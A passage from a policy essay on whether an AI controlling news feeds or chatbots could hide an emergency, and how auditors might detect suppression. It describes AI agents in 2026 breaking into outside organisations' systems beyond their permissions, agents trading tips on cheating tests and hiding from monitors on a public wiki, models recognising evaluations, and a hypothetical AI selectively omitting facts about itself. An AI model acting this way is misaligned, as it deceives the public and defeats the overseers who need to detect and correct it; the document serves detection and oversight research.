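As the last section showed, hiding 30 per cent of exposures is enough to stop a story with R = 1.3. Suppression works best while few people have heard the news, which is also when an audit needs the most feeds. Some level of suppression could therefore slow a weak story without an audit of this size detecting it, as the overall argument requires.

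These have to be separate feeds. If 135 people each load their feed ten times, the auditor has 1,350 observations but much less information than 1,350 separate feeds would give, for the same reason TikTok's hourly counts were misleading. With a correlation of 0.5 between loads by the same person, the 1,350 loads would give about as much information as 245 separate feeds.

An auditor may also not know which story to look for. Testing 1,000 subjects with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each would produce about 50 false alarms even if the AI suppressed nothing. A stricter test could limit the risk of any false alarm across all 1,000 to 5 per cent. For stories that normally appear in 10 per cent of feeds, it would need about 4,100 feeds in each group, about three times as many as before, so a well-funded permanent panel could manage it.

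A bigger problem is that outsiders usually have no unaffected group for comparison. If an AI demotes a story for everyone, it will appear in, say, 7 per cent of feeds in both groups, and outsiders can't tell from the data that it would otherwise have appeared in 10 per cent. Sampling more feeds would only make the 7 per cent estimate more precise.

Auditors might compare the story's spread with that of stories that drew similar early reactions, or with its spread on another platform, but any difference could reflect what users wanted to see rather than suppression. A chronological feed is another possible baseline, with the drawbacks already described. The platform could create a better one by exempting a random group of users from the change in ranking, as Twitter did when it kept 1 per cent of its users on the chronological timeline. Outsiders would need access to the results and some assurance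 that the group's feeds had not been altered.

### Access to the data

On 14 August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, one of researchers' best tools for watching Facebook and Instagram. It let them follow public posts and the reactions to them, and the Media Ecosystem Observatory used it to measure the effects of the Canadian block.

The European Commission had begun to investigate Meta that April, partly over the lack of a tool for outsiders to monitor public debate and elections in real time. Punto Informatico's *DSA* links this part of the case to the closure of CrowdTangle. This part was still open in November 2026, as was an inquiry into the visibility of political content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta did agree to let users explain their complaints and attach evidence when they appeal against moderation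 decisions, including demotions, but this will help only people who know that Meta has demoted their posts.

The investigation falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population visit each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must assess the risks their algorithms create, pay for independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of designated services, but testing a chatbot for gaps in its answers requires different methods.

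Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that since 2023 platforms have had to give eligible researchers access to publicly visible data, in real time where technically possible. This data can show that a post exists and how many people liked it, but generally not which users the system showed it to. Since October 2025, researchers who meet stricter conditions have also been able to apply through national regulators for non-public data. This could include records of who saw what, which would be far more useful for detecting demotion.

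The second route has barely been tried. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting with platforms to help launch the first requests.

Enforcement of the first route has gone further. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of this to X's failure to give researchers proper access. X had approved barely 5 per cent of their requests, according to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org. The Commission also ruled that platforms may not place a general ban on eligible researchers collecting public data automatically, and that taking more than two months to process a request counts as undue delay. Two months would be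 very slow in an emergency, so researchers would need access before one began.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. According to Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, X committed to processing eligible researchers' applications faster, letting them collect public data, and giving them free access to its data interface. He doubts that these commitments will last, because X offered them under threat of daily penalties and a court could still overturn the decision. MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators judged the plan inadequate overall and that X has six months to carry it out. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States has joined the effort to overturn the fine.

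Even full access to a platform's records might not reveal covert control by an AI that could alter them before researchers received them. Researchers could check for tampering by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feeds, then comparing those recordings with the platform's records. If the platform's records listed a warning about poisoned water that had never appeared on the volunteers' screens, that would be strong evidence of a fault or tampering. The check would not detect demotion of posts if the platform recorded the resulting feeds accurately, so researchers would still need a comparison group whose feeds had not been manipulated.

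## Chatbot answers and what they leave out

A demoted post is still on the platform, and researchers can record what appeared above it. An answer engine, a chatbot or search summary that gives one composed answer instead of a list of sources, leaves them much less to compare. An AI that controlled one could keep a relevant fact from people by omitting it from an answer, without stating anything false.

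Any chatbot answer leaves out far more than it includes, so what counts as an omission depends on which details are relevant. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), written by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC, offers a workable standard. A missing detail is a failure if leaving it out makes the answer inaccurate or misleading.

Suppose a woman in the nurse's town asks a chatbot whether the tap water is safe, a week after tests found lead in it. The chatbot could reply that the city tests its water every month, publishes the results and meets the national standard for bacteria. All of that could be true, but it leaves out the lead, and she would probably go on drinking the water. Other kinds of bad answer may be easier to detect. If the chatbot refuses to answer, she knows she has to look elsewhere. If it says the tests found no lead,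 anyone with the results can prove it wrong. If it calls worried residents "hysterical", she may notice the slant.

### Why an omission is hard to see

A reader looking at a page of ten search results can at least see that other sources exist and scroll down to them. A chatbot's answer has no further results to browse. It may link to the sources the system used, but those links are of little help in finding what was left out.

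Chatbot answers are also private, and they vary with the wording of the question, the user's location and chance. In 2025 a Canadian broadcaster asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and the answer was yes, mainly against Canada and Mexico. A Belgian broadcaster asked Perplexity, another chatbot, the same question, and the answer was yes, mainly against the European Union. Because answers ordinarily vary this much, two neighbours who got different answers about their water would have little reason to suspect suppression. They also couldn't tell from either answer how many other people were asking.

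If every sentence in a chatbot's answer is true, checking them one by one doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. To notice an omission, the reader has to know what a complete answer would contain, and someone asking the question may not know that.

### How many people get their news this way

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people worldwide use them for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source. According to Press Gazette, the same survey found no growth in Britain or the United States.

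The Institute separately surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries in August and September 2026. According to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), 8 per cent overall and 12 per cent of Americans had used AI for news in the previous week. Santamato's *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (2026) reports that the share rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 6 and then 9 per cent in the six countries with earlier figures.

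Far more people read AI answers they did not ask for. In the nine-country survey, 57 per cent had come across AI in a search engine that week. News sites also publish AI summaries of their own articles, and *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of respondents had seen one in bullet points. An omission in an AI answer could therefore affect people who have never opened a chatbot.

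Search summaries also seem to make people less likely to read further. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on browsing records that 900 American adults shared for March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent. When a page had no summary, they clicked on a search result in 15 per cent of visits. This wasn't an experiment, and Google may show summaries mostly for questions that a sentence or two can answer, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference.

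In a survey across 27 countries, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they often or always clicked through to the original source, which would be a little under half of the users. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or exaggerate such habits.

The Reuters Institute found that Google shows a row of news stories instead of an AI Overview for some searches about developing events. This gives some protection in the first hours of an emergency. It would help less in a slow emergency, which Google might not treat as breaking news for months.

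### The broadcasters' test

The largest test of chatbots' news answers so far is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), run with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025, and told each to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

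Of the chatbot answers assessed, 45 per cent had at least one significant problem. The most common was poor sourcing (31 per cent), followed by inaccuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent), which is the closest of the three to omission. Copilot gave the shortest answers, and 23 per cent of them lacked necessary context, compared with about 10 per cent for the other three chatbots. Refusals had almost disappeared, at 17 out of 3,113 questions. This is probably better for users most of the time, but it means that a chatbot with poor information will usually answer anyway.

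Sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An AI-caused emergency would be more like the earthquake, since the facts would change from day to day.

These figures describe chatbots from mid-2025, and the technology has changed since. The share of answers with significant problems on the BBC's own questions had already fallen from 51 per cent in its first test, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in this one. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because chatbots compete with them for readers, and they did not test answers written by people in the same way. Whether an answer is missing context is also a matter of judgement. Individual broadcasters found missing context in 4 to 24 per cent of answers, although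 some of that spread may reflect real differences between languages.

The closest thing to a successor is a Polish replication presented in January 2026. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that its results were similar to those in other countries.

### Where a fact can drop out

A chatbot usually searches for documents before answering a question about the news. A new event won't be in its training data, so if the search misses a report, the answer will almost certainly miss it too. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* gives an example from the broadcasters' test. Perplexity wrongly answered that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had published nothing about accusations that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. In Georgia, it treated a lack of articles on the national broadcaster's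 site as a statement by the broadcaster that Musk had not made the salute.

The Georgian broadcaster also found that most answers relied on English-language summaries, even when it had asked for its own reports. This would make it easy to miss an emergency that only local journalists were covering, in a language with few speakers. If a chatbot relies on a search engine, an AI that demoted a report in the search index could remove it from the chatbot's answers without changing the chatbot itself.

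Next, the system uses some of the documents it found and ignores others. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, examined more than 2,500 links in answers to 100 news queries in late 2025. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports that on average each tool gave 34 per cent of its news citations to a single outlet. The BBC received 41 per cent of the news links in Google's AI Overviews and none in ChatGPT or Gemini. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* reports that the Guardian appeared in 58 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and the Telegraph in 4 per cent.

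The reasons seem to be mainly commercial. The BBC tries to block AI companies from collecting its pages, and the Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Still, if only the BBC had a story, ChatGPT's users might not get it until another outlet covered it. That could take minutes for a big story but weeks for a report about one town's water.

A model can also drop facts when it condenses its sources. When an Italian broadcaster asked Copilot about the recovery of the sunken yacht Bayesian, the answer left out the death of a diver almost a month earlier, which had seriously delayed the work. ChatGPT's answer to a Belgian question on climate change stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, but omitted the source's explanation that researchers had enough information to study only 29 of them. The share was therefore 86 per cent of the events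 studied, but the answer made it look like 11 per cent.

Losses at these steps add up even when nobody intends them. If a fact has an independent 80 per cent chance of surviving each of the three steps, it will appear in about half of the answers (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Anyone looking for deliberate omission has to distinguish it from these unintended losses.

### Hidden instructions and training

Companies also give their chatbots standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally don't see. In February 2025, within about a week of Grok 3's release, users found that its prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. With that instruction, Grok could have answered a question about who spreads misinformation by listing real offenders and citing real sources, but leaving out Musk and Trump.

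Users found the instruction when they asked Grok who the biggest spreader of misinformation was, and the reasoning it displayed before answering referred to the instruction. They could also get Grok to print the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and xAI had removed it once people pointed it out.

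The discovery is partly reassuring, because ordinary users made it within a few days and without special access. But they had two advantages they might lack in an emergency. Musk owned the company, so many people thought to test what Grok would say about him. The instruction was also written in plain English, in a prompt that xAI had chosen not to protect.

That May, another unauthorised change to Grok's prompt made it bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. People noticed within hours because the claims were so out of place. xAI then began to publish Grok's prompts. Omissions are harder to notice than this kind of addition, because a user has to ask the right question and already know part of the answer.

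Training can have the same effect as a hidden instruction, but it leaves no written instruction to find. The clearest evidence comes from Chinese models, whose developers must follow state censorship rules. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked chatbots from China and elsewhere about Chinese politics, and found that the Chinese ones refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Many of these failures are easy to spot, because a user who is refused an answer about the Tiananmen massacre can infer that the subject is forbidden.

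*Information suppression in large language models* (2025), by Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara, compares the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the answer or reworded. The model tended to drop references to government accountability and to people organising.

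This is about as close as anyone has come to observing a model leave information out as it answers. The method depends on the model's reasoning being visible and complete, though, and a company can hide that reasoning. The researchers also knew which subjects the Chinese government censors, and nobody would have such a list for an emergency that had just begun.

### Whether readers notice

As of 2026, no experiment seems to have directly tested whether people notice when a chatbot's news answer leaves out a fact. The best evidence is about ordinary articles. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher asked 1,261 Americans to read about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another. Some read only the arguments for merging, some only the arguments against, and others both.

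Those who had read half the arguments were about as likely as the third group to think they had enough information. Most of them recommended whatever their half favoured, and most expected other people to agree. When some of them later saw the missing arguments, their recommendations moved much closer to the third group's.

So people may not notice an omission, and it can change their decisions. The second finding also suggests that the damage is often reversible once people learn the missing facts. But the school was imaginary, and the readers had no reason to be suspicious. Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes might be more careful, although ECO reports that 72 per cent of people who use AI for news say they trust the answers.

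The experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give people chatbot answers about a real but obscure event, with one important fact removed from half of the answers, then ask the readers what happened, how serious it was and whether anything seemed to be missing.

### A coverage audit

An auditor can look for omissions by checking answers against a list of facts, which readers don't have. She writes down ten established facts about an event, asks several systems the same question many times, and marks which facts each answer contains. The table shows hypothetical results for the contaminated water case, with 100 answers from each of three systems.

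| Established fact | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The city changed its water source in April | 95 | 90 | 94 |
| Residents complained about the smell in May | 60 | 55 | 66 |
| Tests in August found lead | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| The level was nine times the legal limit | 80 | 72 | 85 |
| Hospitals have treated forty people | 75 | 70 | 80 |
| Infants are at the greatest risk | 50 | 58 | 62 |
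| Boiling the water does not remove lead | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| The water company says the supply is now safe | 70 | 66 | 85 |
| An AI system had set the dose of the chemical that protects the pipes | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| The regulator has opened an investigation | 70 | 65 | 76 |
| **Average number of facts per answer** | **7.0** | **6.75** | **7.1** |

System C has the best average score but almost never mentions that an AI system was involved. The auditor has to compare the systems fact by fact, because a good average can hide a selective omission.

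This takes far less data than an audit of feeds. By the formula used for feeds earlier, an auditor who wants to detect a fall in one fact's coverage from 60 to 30 per cent needs about

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.3² ≈ 39

answers from each system. Comparing ten facts across three pairs of systems means 30 tests, and a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms raises the number to about 80. One person could collect that many in a day.

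If someone asks a chatbot the same question a hundred times in one afternoon, every answer may depend on the same few search results. Loading one person's feed over and over has the same problem. It would be better to spread the questions over several days, places, accounts and wordings.

Marking the answers takes longer than collecting them. Journalists in the EBU's test reported that thoroughly checking a single answer could take hours. Checking an answer for ten known facts is much quicker, but 300 answers still require 3,000 decisions, ideally made by two people working separately. A language model could do a first pass, as long as it isn't one of the models in the audit.

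The table also doesn't show why System C leaves out the AI system. Perhaps it cannot retrieve the one newspaper that reported the AI system's role. The auditor can test this by pasting that newspaper's article into the chat and asking for a summary. If the summary still omits the AI system, retrieval isn't the problem. She can then change the article so that a human engineer sets the dose, and ask again. If System C mentions the engineer in 60 summaries out of 100 but the AI system in only four, the difference would be very hard to explain innocently. She can make this comparison because she controls the input, which outsiders studying a feed usually can't do.

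The method depends on having the ten facts. Early in an emergency, people may not agree on them, and journalists may not have found the most important one. A coverage audit can detect when a chatbot leaves out facts that newspapers have already printed, but not when it leaves out information that only the AI has.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a chatbot only responds to questions. Nobody learns about a flood by asking for a recipe, so leaving the flood out of the answer changes nothing. A feed shows people news they weren't looking for, so whoever controls it has more to suppress.

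People cannot ask about what they have not heard of, but this alone does not answer the objection, because people who never ask would learn nothing from an honest chatbot either. Omission does harm only if the chatbot has replaced a source that would have shown them the news unprompted. That happens when people ask for the latest news in general. In the nine-country survey, 46 per cent of those who used AI for news had done this, or roughly 4 per cent of all respondents. Some chatbots also offer briefings that nobody has to request, such as OpenAI's Pulse feature, launched in September 2025. The objection therefore holds for most people today, but it will weaken if such briefings replace front pages and news bulletins.

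A second objection is that anyone can repeat a question to a chatbot, which is impossible with someone else's feed. Repetition works well against accidental omissions. A reader who asks three times has only about a 6 per cent chance (0.4³) of missing a fact that appears in 60 per cent of answers, but an 88 per cent chance if it appears in 4 per cent, as with System C. And a reader who doesn't know that anything is missing will not ask three times. She might ask a follow-up question, which is the most common way people use AI for news, and "What caused it?" would be much harder to answer without either mentioning the AI system or saying something false.

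Comparing rival systems is a better check, because only one person has to do it. A journalist who noticed that two chatbots mentioned the AI system and a third did not could publish the question, and thousands of readers could try it themselves. The think tank found that the tools draw on very different outlets, so a fact that is missing from one for commercial reasons will often be in another.

But the systems are less independent than they look. Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models, so agreement between Copilot and ChatGPT is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated systems. Chatbots with different models may still depend on the same news agency or search index. If that shared source omits a fact, all of them will omit it, and comparing their answers won't reveal the omission. Competition makes it quite unlikely that one company's chatbot could hide a widely reported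 fact for long, but it offers much less protection for a fact that only one or two outlets have reported.

The objection about rivals also assumes that a system gives auditors the answers it gives everyone else. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, although not as well as people could. A hundred versions of one question about lead in the water, all from new accounts, could reveal an audit, as dummy accounts can on a feed.

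Auditors could make their tests harder to recognise by asking volunteers to put the question from their own accounts, in their own words, during ordinary conversations. They could also collect chats people had already had, which no system could have recognised as part of an audit. Those chats would contain private material, and few would ask quite the same thing, so researchers would need many more than the 80 answers per system that were enough before.

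## Whether the news would arrive by other routes

People who learn nothing about an emergency from a feed or a chatbot may still see it themselves, hear about it on the radio or get a call from a relative. Premise 5 is that these routes would not carry the news in time. Most of them are fast once they start, so the premise depends largely on what each one needs to start, and whether that includes a feed.

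### Direct experience

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The people affected knew at once because they saw a blue error screen, so no ranking system could have hidden the failure from them.

People affected by the CrowdStrike outage couldn't tell the cause from their screens, and some suspected a cyberattack until the company explained. In an emergency caused by AI, people may need to know the cause as much as the damage. If they mistake it for an ordinary fault, they may restart the system that is harming them.

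Direct experience also alerts only the people affected, and only if they can perceive the harm. Flint's residents could smell that something was wrong with their water, but lead has no smell or taste, so they needed tests to find it.

### Broadcasters and newspapers

A broadcaster can interrupt its programmes within minutes of confirming a story. It reaches people who weren't looking for the subject, and viewers know that many others are watching the same bulletin, which helps create common knowledge. When Meta blocked news in Canada, radio and television stations kept broadcasting as usual.

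A newsroom needs someone to tell it about a problem and a reason to believe them. For a fire, a phone call and a camera crew may be enough. For a slow or technical emergency, reporters may need documents or an expert willing to speak, and getting these can take months. Flint residents brought bottles of brown water to public meetings in January 2015, where local reporters could see them, but national interest didn't rise until a year later.

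### Alerts to phones

Governments can reach most of a population within seconds through cell broadcast, which sends one message to every compatible phone connected to the chosen masts. It needs no app, internet connection or list of phone numbers. The British government estimated that its national test in April 2023 reached about 80 per cent of compatible phones. In January 2025 the government used the system to warn about 4.5 million people in Scotland and Northern Ireland about Storm Éowyn.

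Such an alert would be hard for a ranking system to counter. Everyone in a street hears the alarm at the same moment, so they all learn about the danger and realise that their neighbours know too.

Phone alerts arrive within seconds of being sent, but officials can be slow to send them. On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red warning for heavy rain in Valencia before eight in the morning. The regional government did not send a phone alert until 8.11 that evening, more than 12 hours later, when many people were already trapped by the floods. More than 220 people died in the province.

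Officials might hesitate even longer over an emergency caused by AI. They can send a phone alert telling people to move upstairs in a flood, but it isn't clear what they should tell the public to do if AI agents were quietly copying themselves onto other companies' servers.

### Private messages and professional networks

A private message can reach a friend in seconds, and the friend has a reason to trust it. WhatsApp's encryption prevents its servers from reading messages, so an AI running on those servers couldn't pick out warnings about one subject. An AI that could change the app might be able to, because the app decrypts messages on the phone.

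A messaging company can also slow widely forwarded messages regardless of what they say. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped people from sending a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already passed through five or more people. WhatsApp reported that the number of such messages fell by 70 per cent. The company wanted to limit rumours, but the rule would also slow a true warning that strangers were passing on. It would not slow a message sent directly by someone who had seen the danger.

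Professional networks are smaller, but they connect people who can recognise a problem and act on it. In August 2015 Elin Betanzo, a water engineer, warned her old schoolfriend Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician in Flint, that the city's water might contain lead. Hanna-Attisha checked hospital records and found that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood had roughly doubled since the city switched its water supply. She announced this at a press conference on 24 September. State officials disputed her figures at first, but the city returned to its old supply on 16 October. This was the most important decision, and it came about three months before national interest rose.

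Security engineers can be faster still. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a back door that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, and reported it to a security mailing list on 29 March. Red Hat and the US government's cybersecurity agency issued warnings the same day. The compromised version had been available for about five weeks, and the warnings came only because Freund had investigated the delay.

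### How independent these routes are

Many journalists look for stories in the same feeds as everyone else. In a 2022 Pew survey of nearly 12,000 American journalists, 94 per cent used social media for work, and 69 per cent named Twitter as one of the two sites they used most. In *Twitter's influence on news judgment*, Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux asked working journalists to rate headlines, some made to look like tweets and others like Associated Press reports. Journalists who relied on Twitter in their work rated both kinds as equally newsworthy, while those who used it less rated the tweets lower.

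That experiment didn't test what happens when a story is missing from a journalist's feed, and journalists may rely less on X now than they did on Twitter. Some newsrooms buy alerts from companies such as Dataminr, which scan public posts directly, so demoting a post in people's feeds would not hide it from those companies. Still, suppressing early posts about an emergency would probably make some reporters slower to call the hospital.

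Officials depend on the same sources to some extent. Eisensee and Strömberg found that American ambassadors were less likely to declare a disaster when other news crowded out coverage of it. Officials also use social media to reach the public. When Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert to phones in January 2018, Governor David Ige learned within two minutes that it was a mistake, but he took about another 15 minutes to post a correction on Twitter. He later admitted that he hadn't known his login details. The agency sent a correction to phones 38 minutes after the alert.

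An AI that controls the feed could also weaken other routes that depend on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that direct experience, newspapers and officials each have a 40 per cent chance of failing to spread the news within a week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. If suppressing the feed raises the failure rate to 70 per cent for newspapers and officials, the chance becomes 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 20 per cent.

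The routes may also come to depend on AI in other ways. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, uses language models to sort through its security alerts. In July 2026, those models flagged an attack on its systems. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the requests, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. If most security teams used the same supplier's models, a misaligned model could hide an emergency from specialists without changing anyone's feed.

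### The EU's crisis powers

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission intervene in feeds and search results during a crisis, which the Act defines as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If the board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can order very large platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, take proportionate measures if they do, and report back. The companies choose the measures. The order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power so far.

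Among other measures, the Act suggests displaying information from public authorities prominently. This could restore much of what a ranking system had hidden, and on several platforms at once. But the Commission would have to know about the emergency first, so Article 36 can only help spread news that has already reached the Commission. The platform's own software would also have to show the notice. If an AI had taken control of that software, somebody would need to check that the notice was appearing on people's phones.

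### How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

In 2026, several companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems or used public websites in ways their developers had not intended. Most of these cases took months to become public, even though nobody has reported that anyone manipulated rankings in them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Delay from the start |
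|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; cause on 21 July | 5 days; 10 for the cause |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 19 June | By 12 August | By 24 September | About 14 weeks |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Three companies (Google's model) | May | July | 18 September | About 4 months |
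| German wiki (OpenAI's agents) | 11 May–22 June | Not disclosed | 4 September | Nearly 4 months |

The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face published its account three days after the attack ended, although it didn't know whose AI was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in a cybersecurity test. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The public had known about the attack for four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents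 had probably carried it out.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents probing the research network from a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store. They took the store offline, and tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. People inside the company had the information but didn't recognise how serious it was.

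The Australian case shows how delays can add up even after a company knows about an incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't write to the government until 10 September. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the responsible agency saw it for almost 36 hours.

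The agency's staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office did not hear until 19 September. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI had taken up to 54 days to record the breach and about 29 more to tell the government, and another 14 passed before the public heard.

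OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. At a parliamentary inquiry in October, it agreed that the breach might never have become known without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay and said the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

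Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, whose security system removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems, and Anthropic didn't find out until its review. An automatic system can therefore stop one harmful act without anyone recognising the wider problem.

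Google's models broke into three companies in May during tests run by a contractor called Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it notified the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* contacted it. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google had told the victims and federal authorities, but saw no need to tell the public because the model did no harm and stopped when it identified the companies as real. That judgement is defensible for one incident, but if every company keeps its minor incidents private, outsiders can't see that similar incidents are happening across companies.

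### Evidence that anyone could have seen

OpenAI's AI agents left their messages in public on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits there and exchanged tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* (Gulf News) reports that the site's administrator saw the pages and deleted about 100 a day while the agents created about 400. The administrator apparently took the pages for spam.

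Independent researchers found the pages in late August by searching the internet for signs that AI agents were using public websites to communicate. They published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, citing unnamed employees who had known for weeks.

For more than two months, an important warning sign was on a public website and almost nobody knew. Hardly anyone visited the site, so no manipulation of rankings was needed to hide it. Even the administrator seems to have missed its significance, although about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This case also shows that search can be an early step in discovering a problem. If an AI had controlled the search tools that the researchers used, it might have been able to keep the wiki from them, and no broadcaster or official would have been able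 to notice.

The employees who spoke to Reuters are a better reason for optimism, because a reporter with a source inside a company does not need to find the story in a feed. But this works only if employees know about the problem and are willing to risk telling a reporter. Fewer employees would know if AI agents took over more of the work that lets them notice such problems.

The other discoveries were not fully independent. Anthropic reviewed its tests because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face's monitoring had missed the attack, the other cases might have stayed unknown for much longer. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from its own monitoring, so OpenAI might have found the connection anyway, but it had not acted on earlier alerts.

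### Who has to notice first

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a report for RAND, an American research organisation, on emergencies caused by a loss of control over AI. It finds that detection depends on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with little checking by independent outsiders, and that no clear thresholds exist for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The 2026 cases fit this description. OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether to stop a test, and the Australian agency had to decide how serious an AI break-in was.

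In an emergency like this, specialists almost certainly have to notice first. The public can't see an AI system gaining access to servers it shouldn't have, and even a large number of worried people would not find it faster than a few engineers with the right logs. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. By the time ordinary people could feel the effects, their attention might come too late to help.

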